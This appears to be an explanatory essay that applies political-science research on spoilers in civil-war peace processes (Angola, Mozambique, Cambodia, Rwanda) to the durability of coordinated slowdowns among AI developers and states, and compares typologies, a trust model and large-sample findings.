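# Spoiler Actors and the Durability of Coordinated Slowdowns in AI Development

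## What spoilers and coordinated slowdowns are

A coordinated slowdown in AI development is an arrangement in which several developers or states limit how fast they advance AI, on the understanding that the others do the same. A pause is the strictest kind. Suppose the leading companies agree to a milder one, in which each spends some months testing its latest model before training a much stronger one. Then a company that never joined publishes a model as strong as theirs for anyone to download. Although no one has broken the agreement, every signatory now has to explain to its investors why it is still waiting, and some of the danger the companies meant to postpone has already arrived.

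Political scientists who study civil wars call people who wreck peace agreements "spoilers", and since the 1990s they have studied which ways of handling them work. How much this research helps with AI depends on how similar software companies are to warlords, and on the face of it they are not very similar.

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Compute means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI, or the number of calculations those machines perform. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough compute can then run and change the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower close part of the gap without repeating all of the leader's research.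 Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

The idea of a coordinated slowdown gained mainstream support in the AI industry in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for one. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. By mid-September the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

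The prisoner's dilemma explains why somebody might defect but treats all defectors alike, whereas research on spoilers starts from the claim that defectors differ.

### Stedman's definition and his four questions

The term "spoiler" comes from the political scientist Stephen Stedman, whose *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997) defined spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who "use violence to undermine attempts to achieve it".

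"Spoilers exist only when there is a peace process to undermine", Stedman (2000) wrote in a reprint of *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, which means after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact. Before that there are rebels, bandits and terrorists, but no spoilers. Stedman called it a tough call whether the Bosnian Serbs were spoilers when NATO bombed them in 1995, because it was debatable whether a peace process existed by then. The condition matters just as much for AI. A company that raced ahead with a release while no rival had accepted any limit was competing rather than spoiling. The same release a year later might make it a spoiler if it went against a public agreement between rivals.

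Stedman asked four questions about any spoiler, one of which is whether it is inside or outside the agreement. An inside spoiler has signed the agreement but fails to do what it promised, while an outside spoiler never joined, either by choice or because others excluded it. Inside spoilers tend to work by stealth, complying just enough to seem sincere, because they gain from the agreement as long as others believe in their good faith. Outside spoilers are more likely to attack it openly.

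Another question is how many spoilers there are, because a measure that weakens one may embolden the next.

The most important question in the theory is what type of spoiler a party is. A limited spoiler has a specific aim, such as the redress of a grievance, a share of power or safety for its followers. A total spoiler wants exclusive power, sees the world in all-or-nothing terms and does not change its mind, so it signs agreements only as a tactic. A greedy spoiler falls between the two. Its aims grow when pursuing them takes little sacrifice or risk and shrink when it takes more, and "greedy" refers to this change rather than to a motive of greed. A limited spoiler may still make heavy sacrifices for a small demand that it considers non-negotiable, because "limited" describes only its aim.

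Finally, Stedman asked whether a spoiler's leader or its followers drive its behavior. If the leader does, a new leader can turn a total spoiler into a limited one. If the followers do, replacing the leader changes little, and a leader who signed an agreement sincerely may stall for fear of a revolt by hard-liners.

### Strategies for managing spoilers

Stedman wrote the theory for custodians, the outside parties that oversee an agreement and respond to those who threaten it. In the civil wars of the 1990s, the custodian was usually the United Nations, but sometimes a state or group of states. Stedman sorted custodians' responses into three strategies, from the most conciliatory to the harshest.

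- **Inducement** gives the spoiler some of what it wants in return for compliance. The demand may rest on fear (more protection), on fairness (a larger share) or on justice (recognition), and the custodian has to judge whether the claim is honest. Stedman thought that custodians reached for inducement by default, without asking whether it suited the spoiler in front of them.
- **Socialization** sets standards of acceptable conduct and uses persuasion, reward and reproach to bring the spoiler to accept them. It is slow, and it needs agreement among the custodians about which demands are legitimate.
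- **Coercion** threatens or imposes costs. It includes threats tied to a demand, outright force, and the threat that the custodian will pack up and leave, which also punishes everyone who kept their word.

The departing-train strategy is a variant of coercion that matters a good deal for AI. The custodian declares the spoiler's demands illegitimate, announces that the process will go ahead on schedule with or without the spoiler, and protects the parties that remain. Stedman saw this as a gamble that those parties would grow strong enough to deal with the spoiler by themselves, and thought it left the custodian exposed to their demands in the meantime.

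Stedman recommended inducement for limited spoilers, provided the other parties can accept the concessions. For greedy spoilers, he recommended long-term socialization with some coercion to set limits, because inducement alone encourages them to demand more. He saw only two options for total spoilers, defeat by force or the "departing train" strategy. He based these findings on five cases from the 1990s and called them provisional.

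All of this depends on diagnosing why a party cheats, which is hard because the same act can have several causes. A party that signs an agreement and then cheats may fear its adversary, may want the agreement to last but on better terms, or may have signed only to gain time. Stedman was arguing against scholars who attributed all such behavior to fear and therefore expected outside guarantees to cure it. The employees' statement and the prisoner's dilemma rest on that fear-based view, in which everyone would slow down if they could trust the others to do so. If that is right, good verification would solve most of the problem. But if some developer or government wants to win outright, verification will reveal the cheating without removing the motive for it.

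### The forms a slowdown can take

An agreement to slow AI development is durable if its signatories keep complying and it still serves its purpose when someone defects or stays out. Even perfect compliance achieves little if outsiders overtake the signatories. The requirements for durability depend on who made the agreement and who can enforce it.

The loosest form is the company pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the American developer he heads, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He said that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training. The pledge was unilateral, and it becomes part of a coordinated slowdown only when rivals match it. Because the company can withdraw its promise, the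 pledge is durable only if the company still keeps it when a competitor pulls ahead. Outside evaluators cannot force the company to keep it, but they can make a breach hard to hide.

An accord can also be between companies and a government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described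 it as the formal adoption of self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future laws. None of the four layers limits how fast companies may develop AI, so the accord is better seen as a possible basis for a slowdown than as a slowdown itself. An accord of this kind is durable if the companies keep to it after the president's attention shifts or a new president takes office.

Governments can also slow a developer by order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings about its capabilities. These limits did not come from an agreement between the companies, so there was no agreement for a rival to spoil.

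Domestic law goes further than an accord because it binds companies that never agreed to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a paced frontier. It rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under such a law, the state could use its existing enforcement powers against a domestic company that went too fast, but the law would not reach companies abroad. The law is durable if it survives lobbying, the courts and the next legislature, and if foreign developers do not make it pointless.

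A verified treaty between states is the most demanding form of coordinated slowdown and the only one designed to cross borders. Amodei placed global coordination last of three steps, after coordination among democracies, and made it depend on what can be achieved with authoritarian governments and how well anyone can verify compliance. A treaty is durable if its parties stay in, they would detect a secret advance in time to respond, and states outside it cannot develop the forbidden capability on their own.

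### Three candidates for the role of spoiler

A state that does not sign is an outside spoiler, if it is a spoiler at all. As a first guess, the greedy type fits it best. When the leaders slow down, catching up gets easier and overtaking them starts to seem possible, so a government that wanted only to keep pace may come to want more. It may also have a limited grievance that the signatories could address, such as restrictions on the chips it can buy. Only a government that treated supremacy in AI as all-or-nothing would be a total spoiler, and analysts should be slow to reach that conclusion because it rules out bargaining.

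A developer of open-weight models outside the agreement looks like a limited spoiler: it wants customers and reputation, or it believes in open publication. That belief may be the kind of small, non-negotiable aim that Stedman had in mind. The larger problem is the number of such developers, since a bargain with one leaves the market to the others. The question about leaders and followers also applies differently here, because after publication the users hold the model, and new management at the developer cannot recall it. People already argue publicly about openness and distillation. Willison, a blogger on AI, quotes a statement that called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" and added that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights.

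A company that signs a slowdown agreement and then defects is the closest match to the original idea of a spoiler, which comes from the study of civil wars. It is an inside spoiler, probably a greedy one, and would naturally act by stealth. It might classify a major training run as a routine update, or secretly keep its strongest model for internal use. But it would do the same out of fear if it suspected that a rival was already cheating. Its chief executive may also be sincere about the agreement while its investors are not.

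### How far the comparison stretches

These candidate spoilers use no violence, and they usually break no law, since a state is free not to sign a treaty and a voluntary pledge is not legally binding. They may not even want the slowdown to fail, because a company that cheats gains most when everyone else keeps to the slowdown.

The absence of violence is the easiest of these differences to deal with, because later writers on civil wars had already stopped requiring spoilers to be violent. In *Peace Building and Spoilers*, Newman and Richmond (2006) counted as spoilers groups and tactics that actively seek to hinder, delay or undermine a settlement, by various means and for various motives. INSS's *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace* describes opponents in democracies who lack the capacity for force and instead work through institutions, legal mechanisms and the media, as lobbyists do.

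Intent is harder to establish, because even the broad definition requires that a spoiler seek to obstruct, and a company that releases a model on its normal schedule may not be trying to obstruct anything. The word can also be applied too broadly. Newman and Richmond point out that parties labeled as spoilers may have rational objections to the terms, or may want a fairer agreement rather than none. The UN's 2008 peacekeeping doctrine allows for this. According to CoESPU (2020), a publication of an Italian police training center, nonviolent conduct can count as spoiling under the doctrine, but a legitimate dispute over the terms does not. There is also disagreement, above all between the United States and China, about who may call whom a spoiler.

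AI developers also have no custodian, or at best a compromised one. No body oversees them as the UN oversaw the parties to a civil war. For American companies, the closest equivalent is the White House, and Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. That makes the government something like what Stedman called a patron, a potential spoiler's backer who is both the biggest liability and a possible source of leverage.

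In AI, a spoiler is an actor that believes an agreement threatens its interests and acts to undermine it, lawfully or not. An actor qualifies if it continues development knowing that this will defeat the agreement's purpose, even if it does not want the agreement to fail. Staying outside the agreement or arguing openly against its terms does not alone make an actor a spoiler. A developer that has not considered the slowdown at all is a non-party, even if its model does the same damage, and the sensible first step with a non-party is to ask it to join.

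## Spoilers in civil-war peace processes

Between 1940 and 1990, talks settled 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars, as the political scientist Barbara Walter reported in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*. Most civil wars went on until the losing side surrendered, fled or died. In her data, talks succeeded whenever a third party agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the fighters' goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when no third party did.

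When Stedman denied that fear explains all cheating, he was answering Walter, among others. Stedman's five cases fit her view badly, because the UN oversaw all of them and the spoiler still came out stronger in three. Walter could fairly reply that the missions to Angola and Rwanda did more monitoring than enforcing. But Stedman thinks the people running the missions misjudged whom they were dealing with, and that a bigger mission with the same misjudgment might have failed too.

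### Angola: a loser with an army

In May 1991, Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement at Bicesse, Portugal, that Portugal, the United States and the Soviet Union had mediated. Over 18 months, both sides were to gather their troops in camps, send some home and merge the rest into one army. An election would then decide who held the presidency and the national assembly. The agreement gave the loser no ministries or provincial governorships, because both sides had vetoed power-sharing, each expecting to win.

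The UN had a small budget and little freedom to act. It left the parties to disarm themselves, and they didn't. By May 1992 about 70 percent of an estimated 160,000 soldiers had passed through the camps, but only 6,000 had left military service. Desertion and drunkenness wore down the government's army while it waited. UNITA's army kept its discipline, hid weapons and moved soldiers into areas where it had never fought. That August UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, told officials in Washington that his generals believed they could take the country by surprise attack.

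Angolans voted at the end of September 1992. The governing party, the MPLA, beat UNITA by about five to three in the legislative vote. President dos Santos led UNITA's leader, Savimbi, by roughly 49.5 percent to 40, just short of the majority needed to avoid a runoff. Savimbi alleged massive fraud, although the UN's quick count matched the official result. He pulled his generals out of the joint army and went back to war.

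Stedman classes Savimbi as a greedy spoiler and the response to him as inducement. South Africa's foreign minister proposed shelving further elections in favor of a government of national unity, and Washington pressed the MPLA, which had just won, to share power. American diplomats in Angola had argued from the start of the crisis that this would fail, and wanted an ultimatum backed by the threat of US military force. Their superiors in Washington thought Savimbi only wanted a better deal. They had reasons to want to believe this, because the United States had armed him for years and he had friends in the Defense Department and capable lobbyists. In Stedman's reading, the concessions persuaded Savimbi that the outside world would tolerate his return to war.

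UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, returned to serious talks in November 1993. By then the government had rearmed, retaken ground and gained US recognition, the UN had imposed sanctions on UNITA, and 300,000 Angolans had died.

### Mozambique: buying out a guerrilla army

The war in Mozambique had killed 800,000 people when the government and the rebel movement RENAMO signed a peace agreement in October 1992. As in Angola, the plan was to gather the troops in camps, send most of them home, form a joint army and hold an election. RENAMO's guerrillas, whom South Africa had trained and supported, had killed civilians and forced children to fight. Few observers thought RENAMO was sincere, and for a time it stalled on its obligations and boycotted the process for three months.

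Stedman nevertheless classes RENAMO as a limited spoiler. The mediators had noticed that its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted to be recognized as a Mozambican nationalist who had fought for a just cause, not as a South African puppet. The UN's special representative, Aldo Ajello, used that wish to influence him. Leaders of neighboring countries overcame their distaste and received Dhlakama as a national politician, but made clear that this standing depended on his keeping the peace. Ajello also had $15 million from Italy to turn RENAMO into a political party, which he paid out in stages in return for compliance. Stedman counts this as inducement combined with socialization.

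It was an untidy success. The money encouraged Dhlakama to keep finding new grievances, and Ajello gave in to several demands that had no basis in the agreement. In October 1993 he threatened to end the mission and got new promises. The threat weakened as the October 1994 election approached, because the UN had spent $800 million on the process and nobody believed it would leave before the vote. Then RENAMO tried to boycott the election and to reject its result. This time diplomats from Zimbabwe and South Africa told Dhlakama that they would not accept obstruction, and the UN and the United States promised to investigate any fraud. RENAMO withdrew its charges and took its seats in parliament as the opposition.

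Newman and Richmond consider some spoiling a normal part of making peace, which suggests a different reading of Dhlakama's continuing demands. They argue that a party that wants to reshape an agreement can keep outsiders engaged for longer, which may prevent a return to large-scale violence. They also warn that third parties, anxious for their own efforts to succeed, tend to grant concessions that reward obstruction. In Mozambique, outsiders both stayed engaged for longer and made such concessions.

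Mozambique may have fared differently from Angola because Dhlakama was a different kind of man from Savimbi or because he was less able to keep fighting, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Savimbi had diamond mines, suppliers in Zaire and in parts of the South African military, and an army that could plausibly win. RENAMO had almost nothing to sell, its South African patron wanted a settlement, and each side in Mozambique had only a few thousand soldiers left in reserve. Luck also played some part. Four months before the vote, neither the UN nor the American embassy had a plan for a loser who refused to accept defeat, and the officials Stedman interviewed kept telling him that Mozambique was not Angola.

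### Cambodia: two spoilers in one process

Four Cambodian factions signed the Paris Peace Accords of October 1991. The two most relevant here are the Khmer Rouge, under whose rule nearly 2 million Cambodians had died, and the State of Cambodia, the administration that held the capital. The accords offered each a chance at power through an election. Before the election, all the armies were to disarm and a UN mission was to supervise the country's administration. The factions' foreign patrons had tired of the war and pushed them into signing.

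The Khmer Rouge complied intermittently. In May 1992 its soldiers stopped a UN convoy carrying the head of the mission, Yasushi Akashi, and in June it refused to disarm. It complained that Vietnamese forces were still in the country and that the UN had not taken control of the State of Cambodia's administration, which was partly true.

The mission's leaders disagreed over how to respond. The deputy military commander, General Michel Loridon, wanted a show of strength because he thought all the factions would draw conclusions if the UN backed down. Akashi and the force commander, General John Sanderson, thought that threatening the Khmer Rouge meant going to war with it. The countries that had supplied troops would not have supported a war, and fighting one might have broken up the coalition of states behind the accords. A war could also have upset the balance among the factions, because the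 smaller parties drew some of their influence from the Khmer Rouge's opposition to the State of Cambodia. If the Khmer Rouge had collapsed, the State of Cambodia might have tried for outright victory.

So Akashi looked into the Khmer Rouge's demands instead. He found that by "foreign forces" the group meant ethnic Vietnamese civilians as well as soldiers, and that it wanted the existing administration dismantled, although the UN had no staff to replace it. Granting the demands would have meant chaos and the expulsion of an ethnic minority. Akashi concluded that the group wanted what it had failed to win in battle or at the talks, and he adopted what became Stedman's model for the departing-train strategy, in which the peace process goes ahead without the spoiler.

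The election went ahead on schedule. China and Thailand, the Khmer Rouge's old backers, went along with a nonbinding Security Council resolution on economic sanctions, and both supported the vote. Sanderson moved his battalions to guard the election and enlisted soldiers from the other factions to help, arguing that they were protecting a lawful vote from anyone who might attack it. The mission set up its own radio station to answer propaganda and assure voters that their ballots were secret. Akashi remained willing to let the Khmer Rouge return. The Khmer Rouge stepped up its attacks in the spring of 1993 but launched no offensive against the election that May. The party split into factions in 1996, and a year later soldiers who wanted to end the war deposed its leader, Pol Pot.

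The State of Cambodia was the overlooked spoiler. During the campaign, its police beat and murdered members of the opposition. The UN mission mostly kept quiet or complained in private, and the official in charge of supervising the administration resigned in protest. Akashi believed he could not confront the State of Cambodia because the election could not happen without it. Stedman thinks Akashi overlooked how much the State of Cambodia needed him, since the peace process had strengthened it and promised it international recognition. Despite the violence, its leader, Hun Sen, lost the election to the royalist party. His side alleged fraud, threatened that part of the country would secede, and organized riots. The UN accepted a deal that gave Hun Sen far more power than his share of the vote justified. In July 1997 his forces attacked the royalists and drove their leader into exile.

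Stedman counts the UN's handling of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia as a success and its handling of Hun Sen as a failure. The two are hard to separate, because going ahead without the Khmer Rouge made the UN so dependent on Hun Sen. Each spoiler could also use the other as an excuse. Stedman warns that such excuses are often true, and that a party already intent on cheating can hide behind them.

### Rwanda: a threat that reached the wrong party

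The Arusha Accords of August 1993 were meant to end a three-year war in Rwanda that had killed about 10,000 people. President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose government was dominated by a small circle of Hutu, agreed to share power with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi exiles. The exiles would return, and the RPF would supply half of the officers and 40 percent of the enlisted soldiers in a joint army.

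In Rwanda, Hutu extremists rallied around the CDR party and opposed the entire peace agreement. France and the United States wanted the CDR included, but the RPF vetoed this, arguing that a party preaching ethnic superiority had no place in a settlement. The signatories relied on a strong UN force to restrain the extremists, but the UN, shaken by its recent losses in Somalia, sent a smaller one than they had agreed on. On January 11, 1994, its commander, Roméo Dallaire, cabled headquarters that an informant had described militias training for genocide, lists of moderate Hutu politicians to kill, and a plan to murder Belgian peacekeepers so that the UN would leave. He asked for better equipment and for permission to search for hidden weapons on his own. Headquarters ignored the equipment request and told him to search only alongside local authorities, some of whom were part of the plot.

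Habyarimana kept putting off the transitional government he had promised. The UN, urged by the United States, threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the parties carried out the accords. On April 6 Habyarimana gave in. Assassins killed him that night as he returned to the capital. Within hours extremists began murdering moderate Hutu leaders, and then Tutsi throughout the country. They also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. In less than three months more than 800,000 people died, while the UN cut its force and called for a ceasefire and a return to negotiations.

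Stedman classifies Habyarimana as a limited spoiler inside the agreement who feared his own followers, and the CDR as a total spoiler outside it. The threat to withdraw the peacekeepers worked on Habyarimana, but the CDR welcomed it because the peacekeepers were obstructing its plans. Stedman thinks the only approach that might have worked was a larger force that protected the moderates of all parties, backed clear threats against the extremists and disarmed them.

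Stedman's diagnosis of Habyarimana relies heavily on hindsight. Before April 6, the evidence was equally consistent with a president constrained by extremists and a president who was one of them. American officials in Rwanda believed there was no split between him and the extremists. Stedman settled the question on the grounds that Habyarimana yielded and died for it, but by then it was too late for the answer to be useful.

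### What five cases can support

The main finding that Stedman draws is that custodians succeed when their strategy suits the type of spoiler and fail when it doesn't.

| Spoiler | Stedman's type | Main strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, Mozambique | Limited | Inducement with socialization | Success |
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | Total | Departing train | Success |
| State of Cambodia | Greedy | Inducement | Failure |
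| UNITA, Angola | Greedy | Inducement | Failure |
| CDR, Rwanda | Total | Threat of withdrawal | Failure |

Inducement is the only strategy in the table that was used with more than one type of spoiler, so it is the only one that can be compared across types. It worked once with a limited spoiler and failed twice with greedy ones. For greedy spoilers, Stedman recommends long-term socialization with some coercion, but none of the five cases tests this. He argues that it might have restrained Hun Sen and Savimbi, but nobody tried it on either. The five cases also don't include a custodian who defeated a spoiler by force or used air strikes like those NATO launched against the Bosnian Serbs.

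The cases also influenced one another. Some UN staff worked on more than one of them, and southern African governments planned for a defiant Dhlakama because they had watched Savimbi. Stedman acknowledges these limits but still concludes that his findings are robust, because both successes were hard cases in which most experts had expected failure. This supports the view that spoilers can be managed, but it doesn't show that matching strategy to spoiler type caused the successes.

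Unity among outside powers could explain most of the difference between Stedman's successes and failures, with the choice of strategy mattering less than he believes. In both successes, the outside powers agreed on which demands were legitimate, and the spoiler's patrons had cut off or reduced their support. In the failures, the outside powers were divided or indifferent. France kept up friendly relations with the Rwandan extremists and sent arms, and in Angola the American and South African responses undercut the UN's. Stedman treats this unity as something a good strategy needs, but his evidence fits either reading equally well.

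His explanation of why custodians misjudge spoilers is better supported, because the same errors recur across cases. The Americans had worked with Savimbi for years, as the French military had with Rwanda's Presidential Guard, and neither could see its partner as a spoiler. UN officials assumed that anyone who signed an agreement had done so in good faith, and they were so attached to neutrality that they hesitated to criticize violators. Missions that ran into trouble tended to narrow their goal to a single achievement. In Cambodia this was holding an election, and Akashi was so careful to protect it that he let the loser overturn much of the result. Mediators, whose job was to negotiate, kept believing that every dispute was negotiable.

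### The case against types

In *The Perils of Profiling* (2007), Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major rejected sorting spoilers by type. They argued that custodians should ask what a party can get away with before asking what sort of party it is. A faction compares what it gets from the agreement with what it could win by breaking it, and it spoils when it thinks it can change the situation by its own efforts at an acceptable risk. Any party may therefore turn greedy if the opportunity is large enough. Possible outcomes "determine the type of spoiler that may emerge at any given time", a line quoted in *Identifying Spoiling Behavior and Spoiler Management Strategies*, a student paper in E-International Relations that compares the two theories.

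The balance between the factions therefore matters most, especially whether it will hold while they disarm. A party that gives up its weapons has to believe that the custodians have the will, the means and the mandate to step in if its rival gains an advantage. Where the custodians have all three, no faction can expect to gain from spoiling, and it matters much less whether a faction's leader is reasonable.

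Angola best supports this reading. Greenhill and Major accept that Savimbi was greedy, but they attribute the return to war to a weak UN, UNITA's access to outside money and supplies, and the decay of the government's army. Together these gave him an opportunity that he was bound to take after losing the election. His personality did not change between 1992 and 1993, but he returned to negotiations once the government's recovery and sanctions meant he stood to lose more by fighting.

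They explain Mozambique and Cambodia similarly, by whether outsiders had ensured that a party would lose a lot by wrecking the agreement, and much of what Stedman reports fits this explanation. RENAMO had no diamonds and could not have won a quick war. The Khmer Rouge lost Chinese aid and faced peacekeepers who had moved to protect the election. Both cases can be explained without reference to spoiler type.

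Stedman's categories also overlap. Marie-Joëlle Zahar, another critic whom E-International Relations cites, observed that limited and greedy spoilers can have the same characteristics, which leaves only the total spoiler clearly distinct. Even that distinction is unclear in Savimbi's case. Stedman classifies him as greedy, but also writes that he saw the conflict in all-or-nothing terms and believed he had a right to rule all of Angola, which is close to the definition of a total spoiler. A diplomat in the middle of a crisis, without Stedman's hindsight, will find spoilers even harder to classify.

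Stedman's account still has considerable merit. He never ignored the balance of power, and he describes the same decaying army and diamonds in Angola. His greedy type adjusts its aims to the risks, which is how Greenhill and Major say every faction behaves. The remaining disagreement is whether some parties behave differently.

The Khmer Rouge looks like one of them. It lost its patrons, its standing and eventually much of its army, but for years its leaders still didn't settle. Peace became possible when its own soldiers turned on Pol Pot. This fits Stedman's point that a new leader can change a party's type better than it fits the theory that mounting losses persuade leaders to settle. Rwanda is harder for the capability view to explain than Angola is. The same threat of withdrawal brought Habyarimana into line but encouraged the CDR, because they wanted different things from the UN's presence.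 We can describe this as a difference in opportunity only if we already know their aims.

The American diplomats in Angola predicted during the crisis that inducement would fail, based on their reading of Savimbi's ambitions. This suggests that spoilers, though difficult to diagnose, can sometimes be identified before the outcome is known.

The two theories imply acting at different times. Custodians can measure capability before anyone cheats by checking how many soldiers each side has sent home, who controls the mines, and how fast reinforcements could arrive. In Angola, they could have halted the election when only 6,000 soldiers had demobilized, without having to agree on Savimbi's character. A spoiler's aims matter more once an agreement is under attack and custodians have to decide whether a concession will end the demands or encourage more.

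### How an attack destroys trust

Neither theory explains very well how a small group outside an agreement can bring it down without being able to defeat the parties that signed. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argue in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) that extremists do this by exploiting a doubt the moderates already have about each other.

Suppose two sides are making peace, and each has extremists who oppose it. Side A can't tell whether side B's moderate leaders are sincere. If B's extremists then attack, A doesn't know whether B's leaders tried to stop the attack and failed or let it happen. But attacks get through more often when nobody tries to prevent them, so the attack is evidence of bad faith even when B's leaders are innocent, and A trusts them less. If A loses enough trust, it abandons the agreement, which is what the extremists wanted.

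An invented example shows the size of the effect. Say that A starts out 70 percent confident that B is trustworthy. In any given month, the chance of an attack is 30 percent if B is trustworthy and 90 percent if it isn't. Now imagine 100 such months. In 70 of them B is trustworthy, and 21 of those 70 see an attack. In the other 30 it is not, and 27 of those see an attack. That makes 48 attacks, of which 21 happened although B was trustworthy. So after one attack A's confidence should be 21 out of 48, or about 44 percent:

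(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21 / 0.48 ≈ 0.44

If A will continue only while it thinks B is more likely to be honest than not, a single attack has ended the peace.

The 30 percent figure applies when B is strong enough to prevent most attacks if it tries. If B is weak, with poor police and no control over much of its territory, the chance of an attack might be 80 percent even when B sincerely tries to prevent one, and the same arithmetic then gives a very different answer.

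| A's confidence in B (invented figures) | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 70% |
| After one attack | 44% | 67% |
| After two attacks | 21% | 65% |
| After one month without an attack | 94% | 82% |

With a weak partner, A's confidence would fall below half only after eight attacks in a row. The model's most surprising result, which Kydd and Walter stress, is that extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side's moderates look strong, because strong moderates have no excuse for failing to prevent an attack. Starting trust also matters. If A had begun at 90 percent confidence with a strong partner, one attack would have left it at 75 percent and the process would have survived. In their full model, the parties also choose their actions in light of one another's, but the violence works because it changes A's beliefs in this way.

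They tested the idea against the Israeli-Palestinian peace process of the 1990s, which has the right structure although it is not a standard civil war. Hamas, which opposed the process, began bombing in October 1993, three weeks after Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, and the Palestinian leader, Yasir Arafat, signed their first accord, but the process continued. Most Israelis had expected violence to rise, and in 1994 only 35 percent believed that Arafat's organization could control terrorism even after it took over Gaza and Jericho. Further attacks that year also failed to stop the process.

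In January 1996 Arafat won a Palestinian election with 88 percent of the vote, which made him look strong. When Hamas launched its heaviest bombing campaign so far the next month, many Israelis concluded that Arafat could stop the attacks but didn't want to. Support for the peace process dropped sharply, the governing Labor party lost Israel's election that May, and a harder-line government slowed the process to a halt.

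The timing fits the model well, but evidence from one long conflict can't rule out other causes. Israel had killed a leading Hamas bomb-maker before the 1996 campaign, and revenge would explain the attacks without any strategy. Kydd and Walter reply that, in event data from 1991 to 1995, the Palestinian side as a whole did not respond in kind to Israeli actions. This helps, but the data combine Hamas with the organizations it was trying to undermine, and they end before the 1996 campaign.

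The model also complicates Stedman's advice to strengthen the parties that support peace. Strong moderates prevent more attacks, but they take more of the blame for each one that succeeds. One way to address this is to give the other side better evidence of the moderates' efforts than whether attacks occur. Under the Wye agreement of 1998, for example, Israel would withdraw from territory only after the Palestinians had met security conditions, and the CIA would check whether they had. The two leaders signed the agreement even though Hamas had attacked repeatedly in the preceding months. A monitor of this kind can confirm that the partner tried to prevent an attack, even when the attack succeeds.

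### Counting the parties

Case studies and a model do not establish how often a party outside an agreement ruins it. Larger data sets help answer this, and in them outside parties ruin agreements less often than the Rwandan case would suggest.

David Cunningham's *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) found that civil wars lasted considerably longer when they involved more veto players, which are groups that can each keep a war going alone even if all the others settle. The finding comes from monthly data that Cunningham assembled on the parties to civil wars that had begun since the Second World War.

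This is partly because every added party shrinks the range of deals that all can accept. Three hypothetical factions that each insist on 30 percent of the seats in a new parliament can reach a deal, but if a fourth makes the same demand, no division of the seats will satisfy everyone. With more parties, it is also harder to judge how strong each one is, and alliances keep shifting during the talks. Each party also has a reason to sign last, when the others have already committed themselves and will concede the most for its signature.

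The finding concerns how long it takes to reach peace, not how long peace lasts. Causation may also run the other way, since a long war gives movements time to split. But if the finding is right, insisting that everyone sign delays peace.

Many mediators believe that a peace agreement should include every armed group, because those left out will wreck it. In *Partial Peace* (2008), Desirée Nilsson tested this on internal conflicts after the Cold War, using data that recorded the behavior of the government and of each rebel group separately. Separate records matter because researchers who code only whether a country is at peace will count any fighting by a group that didn't sign as the agreement's failure, even when everyone who signed is keeping to it.

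When signatories and excluded groups were considered separately, leaving some groups out did not make the signatories more likely to return to war with each other, though the excluded groups might fight on. Nilsson's explanation is that signatories know who is missing when they sign and expect those groups to cause trouble, so they learn nothing new when the trouble comes. This agrees with Kydd and Walter's calculations, in which an attack that everyone expected did little damage to trust.

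The same explanation limits how far Nilsson's finding applies. If governments and rebels sign partial deals mainly when they think they can live with the outsiders, then the partial deals in the data are mostly ones with manageable outsiders. The finding may not hold for deals that mediators push the parties into against their judgment, or for deals whose signatories count on protection that never arrives. In Rwanda, the signatories knew that the CDR was outside the agreement, but they had expected a UN force that could contain it.

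The danger an outsider poses may also depend on who supports it. Ogutcu Fu, in *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements*, argues that a state that intervened in a civil war keeps influencing its wartime ally's decisions after the agreement, and studies the effect with duration models, which estimate what makes agreements last longer or shorter. Savimbi's suppliers across the border had this kind of influence, and South Africa's decision to let RENAMO settle is an example of it helping peace. In both countries the custodians focused mostly on the rebel leader, although much of what he could do depended on governments that had not signed the agreements.

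## Holdouts and cheats in the ozone, nuclear and biological weapons treaties

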